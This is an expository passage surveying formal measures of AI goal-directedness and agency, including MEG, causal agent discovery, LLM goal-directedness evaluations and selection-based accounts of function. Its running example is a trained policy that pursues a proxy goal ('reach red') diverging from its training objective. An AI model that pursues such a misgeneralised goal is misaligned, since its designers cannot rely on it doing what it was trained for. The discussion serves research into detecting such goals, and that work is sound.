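Every deterministic policy is the best way to pursue some goal, so finding a goal that fits a policy tells an observer very little. Picking a goal first and then measuring how much it helps predict the policy is more informative. MacDermott and colleagues do this with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on Dennett's intentional stance, as *Agents and Devices* does, but compares predictions based on the goal with random guesses rather than with the mechanical rule used in that paper. MEG is calculated only from the policy's behaviour and environment, so a planner and a lookup table that behave identically get the same score.

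### From a utility function to a score

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose the mouse always moves left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The observer first fixes a utility function, which plays the same role as a reward. Here it is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. This alone doesn't predict a particular policy, because a mouse could pursue cheese well or badly. So MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that some policy could attain, and for each one they take the most random policy that attains it. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

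The measure uses the most random policy with a given average utility because any other would include habits that the goal doesn't imply. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.6. So does a mouse that always finds cheese on the left and finds it 60% of the time on the right, but wanting cheese doesn't explain the difference between the sides. The most random policy with an average utility of 0.6 succeeds 80% of the time on both sides.

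For a single decision, all these policies have the same form. The probability of action $a$ after observation $o$ is

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid o)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,o]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',o]}}$$

$\beta$ is called the rationality parameter. At $\beta=0$ the mouse is equally likely to go either way. It almost always goes to the cheese when $\beta$ is large and positive, and away from it when $\beta$ is large and negative. Setting $\beta=\ln 2$ gives a success rate of exactly 80%.

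The observer then finds the member of this family that best predicts the actual policy. A prediction's accuracy is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the action taken, averaged over the policy's actual behavior. For this mouse, $\beta=\ln 2$ is best, and the average is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$. A uniform guess scores $\ln\frac12\approx-0.69$, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the MEG is $0-(-0.69)=0.69$ nats, because the prediction based on the goal assigns each of its choices twice the probability that a uniform guess does.

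For a policy $\pi$ that makes decisions $t=1,\dots,n$, with $|A_t|$ options at each, the definition is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\ln\pi'(a_t\mid o_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A_t|}\right)\right]$$

where $\Pi_U$ is the family of most random policies for the utility function $U$. When there are several decisions, the value of a step depends on later steps, so the algorithm works backwards from the last one. It then adjusts $\beta$, raising it if the real policy earns more utility than the model policy and lowering it if it earns less. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as $\beta$ varies, so this procedure finds the best value.

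An observer who doesn't know which utility function to try can take the highest score over a class of them, such as all those that depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese.

### What MacDermott and colleagues prove

Multiplying a utility function by a nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. A simpler method that fixed $\beta$ at 1 would lack this property. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, doubling the utilities would improve the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse wanted the cheese more. MEG uses the best $\beta$, so halving $\beta$ cancels the doubling and the prediction stays the same. But the multiplier can be negative, so "get the cheese" and "avoid the cheese" always have equal scores. This is another form of Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner.

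MEG is 0 for a policy that acts uniformly at random, and it can't exceed the sum of $\ln|A_t|$ over all the decisions. A policy reaches that maximum if it is the unique best or the unique worst for the utility function. Longer tasks allow higher scores because each additional decision can provide more evidence. The mouse's score of 0.69 is the maximum possible for its task, while a task with a hundred two-way choices allows a score of up to about 69.

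MEG is also 0 for anything the policy can't influence, which is the condition that ruled out the brick. Every policy then has the same average utility, so the most random policy that attains it is the uniform guess, the same baseline that MEG measures improvement against.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about "pseudo-terminal goals". If a policy's actions affect some outcome $T$ only through an earlier set of variables $S$, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards $S$ as towards $T$. They give each value of $S$ a utility equal to the average utility of the $T$ that follows it. Every policy then has the same average utility under both utility functions, so the two make the same predictions. For example, if a door drops a coin when an agent reaches it, and the agent can't affect the coin in any other way, the agent must be at least as goal-directed towards reaching the door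 as towards getting the coin. An observer who suspects a long-term aim can therefore look for evidence of it in the near future, although the evidence won't show whether the agent pursues the nearer outcome for its own sake.

The condition that $S$ carries all of the influence is essential. The red-door agent gets to the door by reaching one end of the corridor, but if $S$ includes only which end it reaches, its score is 0 and it looks aimless. Adding the door's position to $S$ captures all of the influence and gives a score of 0.69.

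### The red-door policy's score

We can treat each episode in the corridor as a single choice between left and right. In training, the red-door policy always reaches the door and always reaches something red, so it scores 0.69 for both goals. Because reaching the door and reaching something red are the same event in training, no measure based on prediction could separate the two goals there.

Now suppose the door is blue and a red box stands against one of the end walls. When the door and the box are at the same end, an agent that goes there reaches both. If their positions are independent, the policy still scores 0.69 for "reach red", but it scores 0 for "reach the door". The agent's steps affect whether it reaches the door, but it can't see the door, so an agent using any of the four possible tables reaches it half the time.

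If the door and the box are always at opposite ends, the agent never reaches the door, and yet its score for "reach the door" returns to 0.69. A model policy with a very negative $\beta$ predicts every step. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They regard MEG as measuring how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and perfect failure is no more accidental than perfect success. For readers who find this odd, they offer a signed variant, which multiplies MEG by the sign of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[U]$. The score for the door is then −0.69. (The earlier corridor, where the box blocked the agent's way, gives the same result, since the agent never reached the door there either.)

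These are the scores for different mixes of corridors:

| How often the door is at the red end | Reach red | Reach the door | Reach the door, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, as in training | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 51% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 49% | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Never | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The jumps around 50% follow from the definition. The model policies receive the same observations as the real one, here only the side the red thing is on. An agent that wanted the door and could see only red would do best to walk to the red end even if the door were there 51% of the time. Wanting the door therefore predicts every step, even though the agent finds the door barely more often than chance. If the observer assumes that the agent can see the door, the jumps disappear. With the door at the red end 80% of the time, the score would then be 0.19, the same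 as for the mouse.

When the door and the box are always at opposite ends, "avoid the door" and "reach red" both score +0.69, so the signed score can't show which goal the policy has. A better reason to prefer "reach red" is that its score stays the same in every row. However, its signed score would change to −0.69 if someone swapped the controls.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent must get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The goal square is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. For each policy, the researchers computed one score for this true reward and another for the best utility function over squares that a small neural network could learn.

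Their first experiment used policies that depart from the optimal action at random, at error rates from 0.1 to 0.9. Some of the scores, in nats:

| Error rate | True reward | Learned utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both columns fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. The gap between them is more surprising, since these policies pursue the true reward apart from random slips. At an error rate of 0.1, a different utility function predicts them about eleven times as well as the true reward does, measured in nats. An optimal policy with no slips scored 37.8 for the true reward, so a few slips removed most of that score.

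The behaviour model is probably responsible. In the family of policies behind MEG, agents make a mistake less often when it loses them more utility, so an agent that loses 10 by stepping onto the cliff should rarely do so. The policies in the experiment make mistakes just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. A utility function with a smaller penalty for the cliff can therefore predict those mistakes better than the one the policies pursue. *Agents and Devices* assumes a constant error rate, which would have suited these policies better.

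The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Goal squares | True reward | Learned utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward drops by more than half between one goal square and three, then rises a little at four. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the score generally falls because more policies do well when a task is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming to do so. The score for the learned utility function stays high because the optimal policy always goes to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy, so it predicts the policy better than the true reward, for which the policy is optimal.

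(With one goal square, the learned function scores lower than the true reward. The search for the best utility function can get stuck at a local peak, so the scores in the right-hand column are lower bounds.)

When someone uses the best-scoring goal to check a policy against its training objective, a mismatch between the two is not enough to show that anything has gone wrong. With four goal squares, the check would suggest that the policy has a narrower aim than its designers intended, even though it goes to the near squares only because they are near and no other policy would earn more of the true reward.

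### What the score depends on

MEG depends on the choice of variables, as behavioural objectives do, and on how finely the observer records them. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend reading MEG as the amount of evidence that a set of variables provides. For an agent that follows instructions, the record also has to include the instruction. Otherwise, an agent that fetches whatever it is told to fetch would look aimless.

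The score also depends on the distribution of situations, as the table of corridors shows. Two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. To calculate the score, the observer must be able to run other policies in the environment, because a record of past behaviour isn't enough. The calculation may also be intractable in large environments. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and call them preliminary.

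### Whether the measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections modify the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy for getting cheese. They object that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence.

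MEG already handles this objection, because it gives a score of 0 for anything the mouse can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard know this, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true but fairly harmless, since the observations contain no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid may still want cheese, but the observer would need to see it in a grid with cheese to find out.

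If a stone replaces the mouse, the score is 0, because a stone has only one option and $\ln 1=0$. In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether MEG handles this case depends on how the case is formalised, because the mouse's choices may lead through different states. But if utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, every policy does equally well and the score is 0, as it is for the unseen door.

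Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, cheese now or cheese later, or just something to eat. One can always add another condition to a goal, and MEG can't distinguish two goals that coincide in every situation the observer considers. New situations can separate any particular pair, as the blue door did, but other pairs will always remain. CliffWorld also shows that the more specific of two goals may be the wrong one even when MEG scores it higher.

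Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's. If one moves away from the cheese, for example, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal graph therefore contains a loop, and the computation that existing methods need to resolve such loops grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious problem for predicting agents that reason about each other, but it is less serious for scoring one fixed policy among other fixed policies, because the observer can treat the others as part of the environment and let each mouse respond to the other's previous move. The score would then apply only when the policy acts alongside those particular policies, which is another case of dependence on the distribution.

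They conclude that a measurement describes how well a system fits an observer's model of it, not a property of the system alone. They don't think such measures are fundamentally misguided, and would accept them as practical tools if researchers stated the assumptions prominently. They propose studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with many agents.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view by a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. To decide whether something is an agent, an observer has to choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to use, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes of behaviour count as adapting. Abel and colleagues call these choices a reference frame, and mention maximum entropy as one principle for deciding what counts as pursuing a goal. Whether a fixed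 policy adapts can depend on the frame. The red-door agent adapts if any change of output counts, since it steps the other way when the red thing changes sides, but it never adapts if adapting means responding differently to the same observation.

They regard the choice of frame as arbitrary, but fixing the frame determines the score. Anyone who uses the same observations, utility function and mix of corridors will calculate 0.69 for the red-door policy and the goal "reach red". Speed also depends on the frame, and people measure it all the time. This comparison makes MEG look slightly better than it is, though, because physicists know how to convert speeds from one frame to another, and there is no rule for converting between scores based on different variables.

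### Separating willingness from ability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor sense of smell, or it may smell perfectly well and not care very much. MEG is 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

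$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is the agent's actual return and $R_c$ is the return of the best policy with the same relevant capabilities. If smell can guide a mouse correctly only 80% of the time, the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has a GD of $(0.8-0.5)/(0.8-0.5)=1$. If its sense of smell is perfect, its GD is $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.6$.

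The measure requires independent evidence of what the agent could have done, which is difficult to get for a frozen table. When the door and the red box are always at opposite ends, the red-door policy never reaches the door. If the agent is considered capable of all four possible tables, the best of them always reaches the door, and GD is −1. If it is considered capable only of what its two rows specify, it is doing the best it can, and GD is 1. Researchers can look for unused capabilities in a frozen language model by giving it a different prompt, but no other task would reveal an unused capability in the table.

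Everitt and colleagues did this with block-stacking tasks. In one, the model gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It isn't told their heights, which lie between 5 and 10 cm, but it can measure any block any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors, then simulated an agent that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The average height of the simulated agent's towers gives $R_c$. Other tasks required dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite random disturbances, or doing all of this without being told the heights in advance.

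They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that required measuring, their scores were so close to 1 that it was uncertain whether they fell short. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

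GD also differed from performance. No model did the disturbed building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but no better than the others at the full task, so their GD was lower. The ranking of the models was similar on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, but encouragement was far from enough to close the gap.

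One alternative explanation is that the models get worse as the text they must track grows longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through all the subtasks in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length wasn't the whole explanation. A failure to plan is harder to rule out. The method assumes that a model knows how to combine the subtasks, and on three of the four tasks the researchers had to hint that its first idea might not be the best. A model may also have learned in training to keep its answers short. Taking few measurements would then serve a different goal from the one in the prompt, and GD measures only the pursuit of the goal that the researchers specify.

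An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate to a goal square in mazes written as text. They trained a small network to decode a map of the maze from the model's activations, then worked out which moves would be best if that map were correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map.

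Mistaken beliefs therefore seem to explain many of the errors, though some of these matches would occur by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Over all moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real maze. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map did slightly worse because they reduced a blurred internal map to a single location each for the agent and the goal. Allowing several candidate locations raised the agreement above that for the real maze, but it also made agreement easier to achieve.

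In another version of the task, the maze contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. These moves would only lower the model's score on the goal in the prompt, whereas the goal "collect keys" predicts their direction.

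## Causal definitions: would the system adapt?

Prediction-based measures compare a goal with what a policy does in a mix of situations the observer has picked. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

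### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs, which have a node for each variable. An arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first while holding everything else fixed can change the second. Changing a variable from outside like this is called an intervention.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right ($D$), but there is ice on the floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. Its final position is $X$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and otherwise on the left, and the mouse's utility $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is $D\to X\to U$. If the mouse goes right, its chance of cheese is

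$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.7,$$

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3.

This graph shows that the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but it doesn't show whether the mouse chooses *because of* the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of $X$ is the slip probability, the mechanism of $U$ is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule, or policy. If someone changes $q$ to 0.1, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that knows this will switch. It will also switch if the ice gets so bad that $p$ falls to 0.25. So arrows run from the mechanisms of $X$ and $U$ to the mechanism of $D$.

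The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. One way to picture this is to repeat the game many times. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the rounds, so the mouse can learn from earlier ones, and the observer looks at its decision rule once the learning has settled. A change to an ordinary variable affects only a single later round, so the mouse can't adapt to it.

Although the mouse adapts to both the slipping and the cheese, it cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. To capture this difference, Kenton and colleagues call some of the arrows between mechanisms terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of $W$ to the mechanism of $V$ is terminal if it passes two tests:

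- The mechanism of $V$ still responds after the experimenter has cut every effect of $W$ on later variables.
- The mechanism of $V$ no longer responds once the experimenter has cut every effect of $V$ on later variables.

Passing the first test means that $W$ matters for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse is standing, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the slip probability, so the arrow from the slip probability isn't terminal. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism passes because nothing in the graph comes after $U$. Passing the second test means that $V$ adapts for the sake of its effects. If the experimenter places the mouse by lottery, regardless of what it chooses, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the cheese's location. A wooden gate that swells in damp weather would fail this test because it would swell even if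 nothing depended on it.

The procedure's first stage finds the arrows by varying one variable at a time while holding all but one of the others fixed, and then applies the two tests. The second stage labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the example, the mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the mouse's position is neither.

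Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent acts optimally in every situation.
- An agent breaks ties between equally good decision rules in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
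- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes by any deterministic rule.

The first assumption excludes some ordinary cases, such as a human and a robot that share a utility, which the procedure merges into a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider the other assumptions more benign, but the second is hard for trained systems to meet, because training often fails to find the best policy.

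### Swapping the controls

Under this definition, whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on when the change is made. If a heater starts to cool the room instead of heating it, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The learned policy is generally not an agent, because it is frozen after training and cannot adapt to a change in what its actions do.

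The red-door policy is an easy case. With the controls swapped, the frozen table issues the same commands as before and walks away from the red thing. If the designers retrain in the swapped corridor, the only table that earns 1 in every episode commands a step right when red is on the left and a step left when red is on the right. Retraining would reverse both rows. Other changes work similarly:

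| Change | Frozen table | Table after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the controls | Same | Both rows reversed |
| Reward the agent for missing the door | Same | Both rows reversed |
| Make both of these changes | Same | Same |
| Paint the door blue and always put a red box at the opposite end | Same | Both rows reversed |
| Keep the door red, but reward touching red paint | Same | Same |

The middle column does not vary, so no arrow enters the mechanism of the table's choice. The table therefore has no decision, no utility and no goal. The right-hand column changes with the controls and the reward, so the training process has the goal of earning the reward by reaching the door. The fourth row distinguishes this goal from reaching something red. Inverse reinforcement learning and maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) could not distinguish the two on the training distribution, but retraining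 can, because it uses the reward again.

The goal that the definition assigns to the training process will normally be the training objective, so the designers learn little, since they wrote the reward themselves. There are exceptions, one of which depends on how much detail the model of the system includes. In actor-critic training, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues find two agents here. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its prediction, and the actor's utility is the critic's prediction, not the reward itself. If an observer models the two components as a single system, there is one agent and it pursues the reward.

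Another exception arises when the graph omits the real utility, because the procedure then labels that utility's causes as utilities. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. With all three included, drawing the blueprint is a decision and the utility is a correct reading. Without the readings, the utility is getting a particular kind of thermometer. Similarly, an observer of the original corridor who recorded only whether the agent touches something red would conclude that the training process aims at red things. Finally, a learning algorithm that responds badly to some changes would violate the second assumption, and the tests could then show a pattern that doesn't match the reward.

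None of these exceptions gives the table a goal of its own. When the table goes to the red box in a corridor with a blue door, we can use the definition to say that retraining would have corrected this, but not to describe what the table is doing instead.

### Actual prediction or counterfactual adaptation

If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's frozen policy network would play as before and lose, while retraining would produce a network that gives territory away. By the causal definition, the network is therefore like the red-door table, and the training process is the agent. *Agents and Devices* implies nearly the opposite, since Orseau and colleagues say the network invites the intentional stance even though it is purely reactive.

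The two accounts agree on how the network would behave in either game, but differ on whether its behaviour in the changed game matters to what it is aiming at in the ordinary one. If a goal is whatever best predicts what a system does, "it wants to win" is an excellent description of a network that will only ever play ordinary Go, but if a goal is a reason that moves a system to act, the description is wrong, because the network would make the same moves even if those moves lost the game.

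Kenton and colleagues give two arguments for preferring their view to that of Orseau and colleagues. First, they argue that compression doesn't work in small settings, because nobody can compress a policy whose full description is already tiny. This is true of the red-door table, whose probability of being an agent ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 depending on how the observer described the device. Second, they argue that a method based only on a system's behavior may mistake accidents such as the rock for agents. This argument seems weaker, because the rock, like the brick, only ever does one thing, so neither the comparison with devices nor MEG gives an observer much reason to call it an agent.

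An observer can also combine the two approaches by running MEG across a set of changed environments, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest. Suppose the red-door policy's controls are normal in half the corridors and swapped in the other half, and the agent can't tell which. Each command then leads to red half the time, whatever the agent sees. The score for "reach red" falls from 0.69 with normal controls to 0, so MEG now agrees with the causal definition. The two views still differ on whether swapped corridors must be included. The causal definition requires them because it defines agency as adapting to changed effects. Someone using MEG to predict behavior can treat them as just more situations, and leave them out if they never expect to meet one.

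MacDermott and colleagues also object that the causal definition gives only a yes or a no. It classes both the rock and the Go network as non-agents, although the network responds sensibly to more board positions than anyone could list. The obvious difference between them is that the rock fits the pipe by accident, while training selected the network for winning. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

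### Purpose from selection history

Philosophers of biology have long used selection to explain purposes. Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), tied function more closely to reproduction by defining a heart's proper function as what earlier hearts did that helped produce more hearts like them. Neither account requires the thing to adapt or to represent its purpose, so a frozen lookup table can have a function.

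The learning algorithm kept the red-door table because the table reached the door and so earned the reward. The table also reached something red every time, so its function is ambiguous in the same way as in a familiar puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at any small dark moving thing, a habit that fed its ancestors because such things were usually flies. Millikan holds that the habit's function is to catch food, because only food helped the ancestors to survive. Other selection theorists, such as Karen Neander, hold that the frog's visual system represents only something small, dark and moving. On Millikan's view, the table's function is to reach the door, which matches the result of repainting the door and retraining.

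On this view, the table malfunctions when it sends the agent to the red box, just as a frog does when it swallows a lead pellet. But a malfunction is only a failure to do what the table was for, which is different from pursuing another goal.

The best-known objection to these accounts is about accidental duplicates. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson. The copy walks and talks like the original, but nothing selected its parts for anything. On Millikan's theory, the copy's heart has no function and the copy has no beliefs or purposes. Millikan accepts this, arguing that the theory is about what functions actually are and doesn't have to fit everything we would say about imaginary cases.

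If someone fills in each row of the red-door table by tossing a coin, one time in four the result will be the same as the trained table. Coin tosses don't select for anything and wouldn't come out differently if the controls were swapped. So the coin-tossed table has no function on Millikan's account, and it isn't an agent in the causal sense even if we include the process that created it. The two tables still take the same steps in every corridor, so if walking to the red box is dangerous, they are equally dangerous.

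The objection seems decisive if we want to use a goal to predict what a frozen policy will do, because two identical policies must behave the same way. But a policy's history is still useful as evidence. Nobody will get a good Go network by tossing coins, so a large network's competence is almost conclusive evidence that something selected for it. Knowing what was selected for then lets us make a reasonable first guess about how the network will behave in situations like those in training.

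### Frozen policies that adapt

Kenton and colleagues say only that learned policies are not agents *in general*. A policy with fixed parameters can still change its behavior when the effects of its actions change, as long as it receives information about the change.

Suppose a lamp in the corridor lights up whenever the controls are swapped. The designers train a new agent with a red door as before, but swap the controls in half of the episodes. The resulting table has four rows:

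| Observation | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| Red thing on the left | Command "step left" | Command "step right" |
| Red thing on the right | Command "step right" | Command "step left" |

Once frozen, this table performs no search, yet it reaches the red thing whichever way the controls work. Whether it adapts its policy depends on what "policy" means. If the policy is the whole table, the policy never changes, and the lamp is just another observation. If the policy is the rule that maps the red thing's side to a command, swapping the controls reverses it, just as retraining reversed the original table.

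Under the second reading, the table also passes both tests for a terminal arrow. It still adapts to the controls when touching red no longer earns anything, so touching red matters for its own sake. And if a conveyor belt carries the agent to one end regardless of its commands (with the lamp off, since nobody has swapped the controls), the table doesn't respond to which end that is. So the procedure labels touching something red as the utility. The training objective was to reach the door, but in a corridor with a blue door and a red box, the table will send the agent to the box. The causal definition therefore finds a goal in a frozen policy without search, and that goal differs from the training objective.

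The result depends entirely on treating the controls as a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues make the general criticism that Kenton and colleagues leave open what makes a variable a mechanism, and that an observer can often model the same system either way. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it. The procedure finds an agent if the observer treats the cheese's position as a mechanism, but not if the observer treats it as an ordinary variable, although the mouse does exactly the same things in both cases. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

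The lamp also shows that meeting the causal definition is not the same as searching internally. The red-door twin searches, but it copes with swapped controls only if its model of them is up to date. The definition depends on whether information about changed effects can influence the choice of action, which is possible in a lookup table and not guaranteed in a planner.

Four rows cope with only one kind of change. If someone removes the bulb, the agent fails again, so the table is far from satisfying the assumption that an agent responds optimally to *every* change. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, deal with such cases by turning Kenton and colleagues' definition into a matter of degree. What they call functional agency has three components:

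- generating actions in the direction of some objective
- representing how actions relate to outcomes
- adapting when that relation changes, so that performance holds up

In their comparison, a thermostat does not adapt. A language model adapts contextually, because it uses the conversation so far to change how it processes information while its parameters stay the same. Some robotic grippers adapt by updating their policy's parameters, and humans can also reflect on their strategy and replace it. The second component goes beyond the original definition, since it concerns what the system represents and not just how it responds. The lamp table would probably not satisfy it, because it pairs commands with observations and never represents an outcome.

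In capable systems, the second component may come with competence. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for extracting that model from the policy. The theorem concerns agents that take on many goals, whereas the lamp table handles one goal under two sets of controls. Still, the theorem makes it unlikely that a frozen network with very broad abilities is just a long list of reflexes. Such a network may still not search, since a policy can contain information about its environment without using it to compare plans.

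A stricter proposal would exclude all of these tables. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent by its goal, memory, environment and policy generator, which produces a course of action at runtime in pursuit of the goal. Under this definition, a robot that follows a predefined trajectory isn't an agent, and neither is a Kubernetes operator, a program that uses a fixed rule to keep a computer cluster in a specified state. The lamp table fails for the same reason, however many lamps it has. The paper offers this as a working definition for building software and deliberately leaves the formal details open, so it doesn't provide a test that an observer could run on a trained network.

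### Intention without planning

Causal models have also been used to define intention, which is narrower than agency because it concerns the particular outcomes an agent acts for. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone who does $a$ intends an outcome if they would not have done $a$ had it made no difference to that outcome. Their definition requires a utility function and a probability for each causal model the agent considers possible. The agent intends to affect a variable if, once that variable is fixed at the value $a$ would give it, some alternative to $a$ becomes at least as good. If so, the agent intends the best value that it thinks $a$ might give the variable. So a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived but did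 not intend the death.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the basic idea but object to the last condition. Their example is an app that recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the app, but the app can't influence it. Under the 2018 definition, the app intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep and doesn't intend the viewing that its recommendations actually cause. Ward and colleagues fix this by asking about outcomes in particular circumstances. In the simplest case, an agent following policy $\pi$ intentionally causes outcome $O$ if there is an alternative $\hat\pi$ such that

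$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{O_\pi}],$$

where the right-hand side is what $\hat\pi$ would earn if $O$ were guaranteed to turn out as it does under $\pi$. They add a minimality condition to exclude side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If the money were guaranteed, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car's destruction were guaranteed, he would still start it, so he doesn't intend that.

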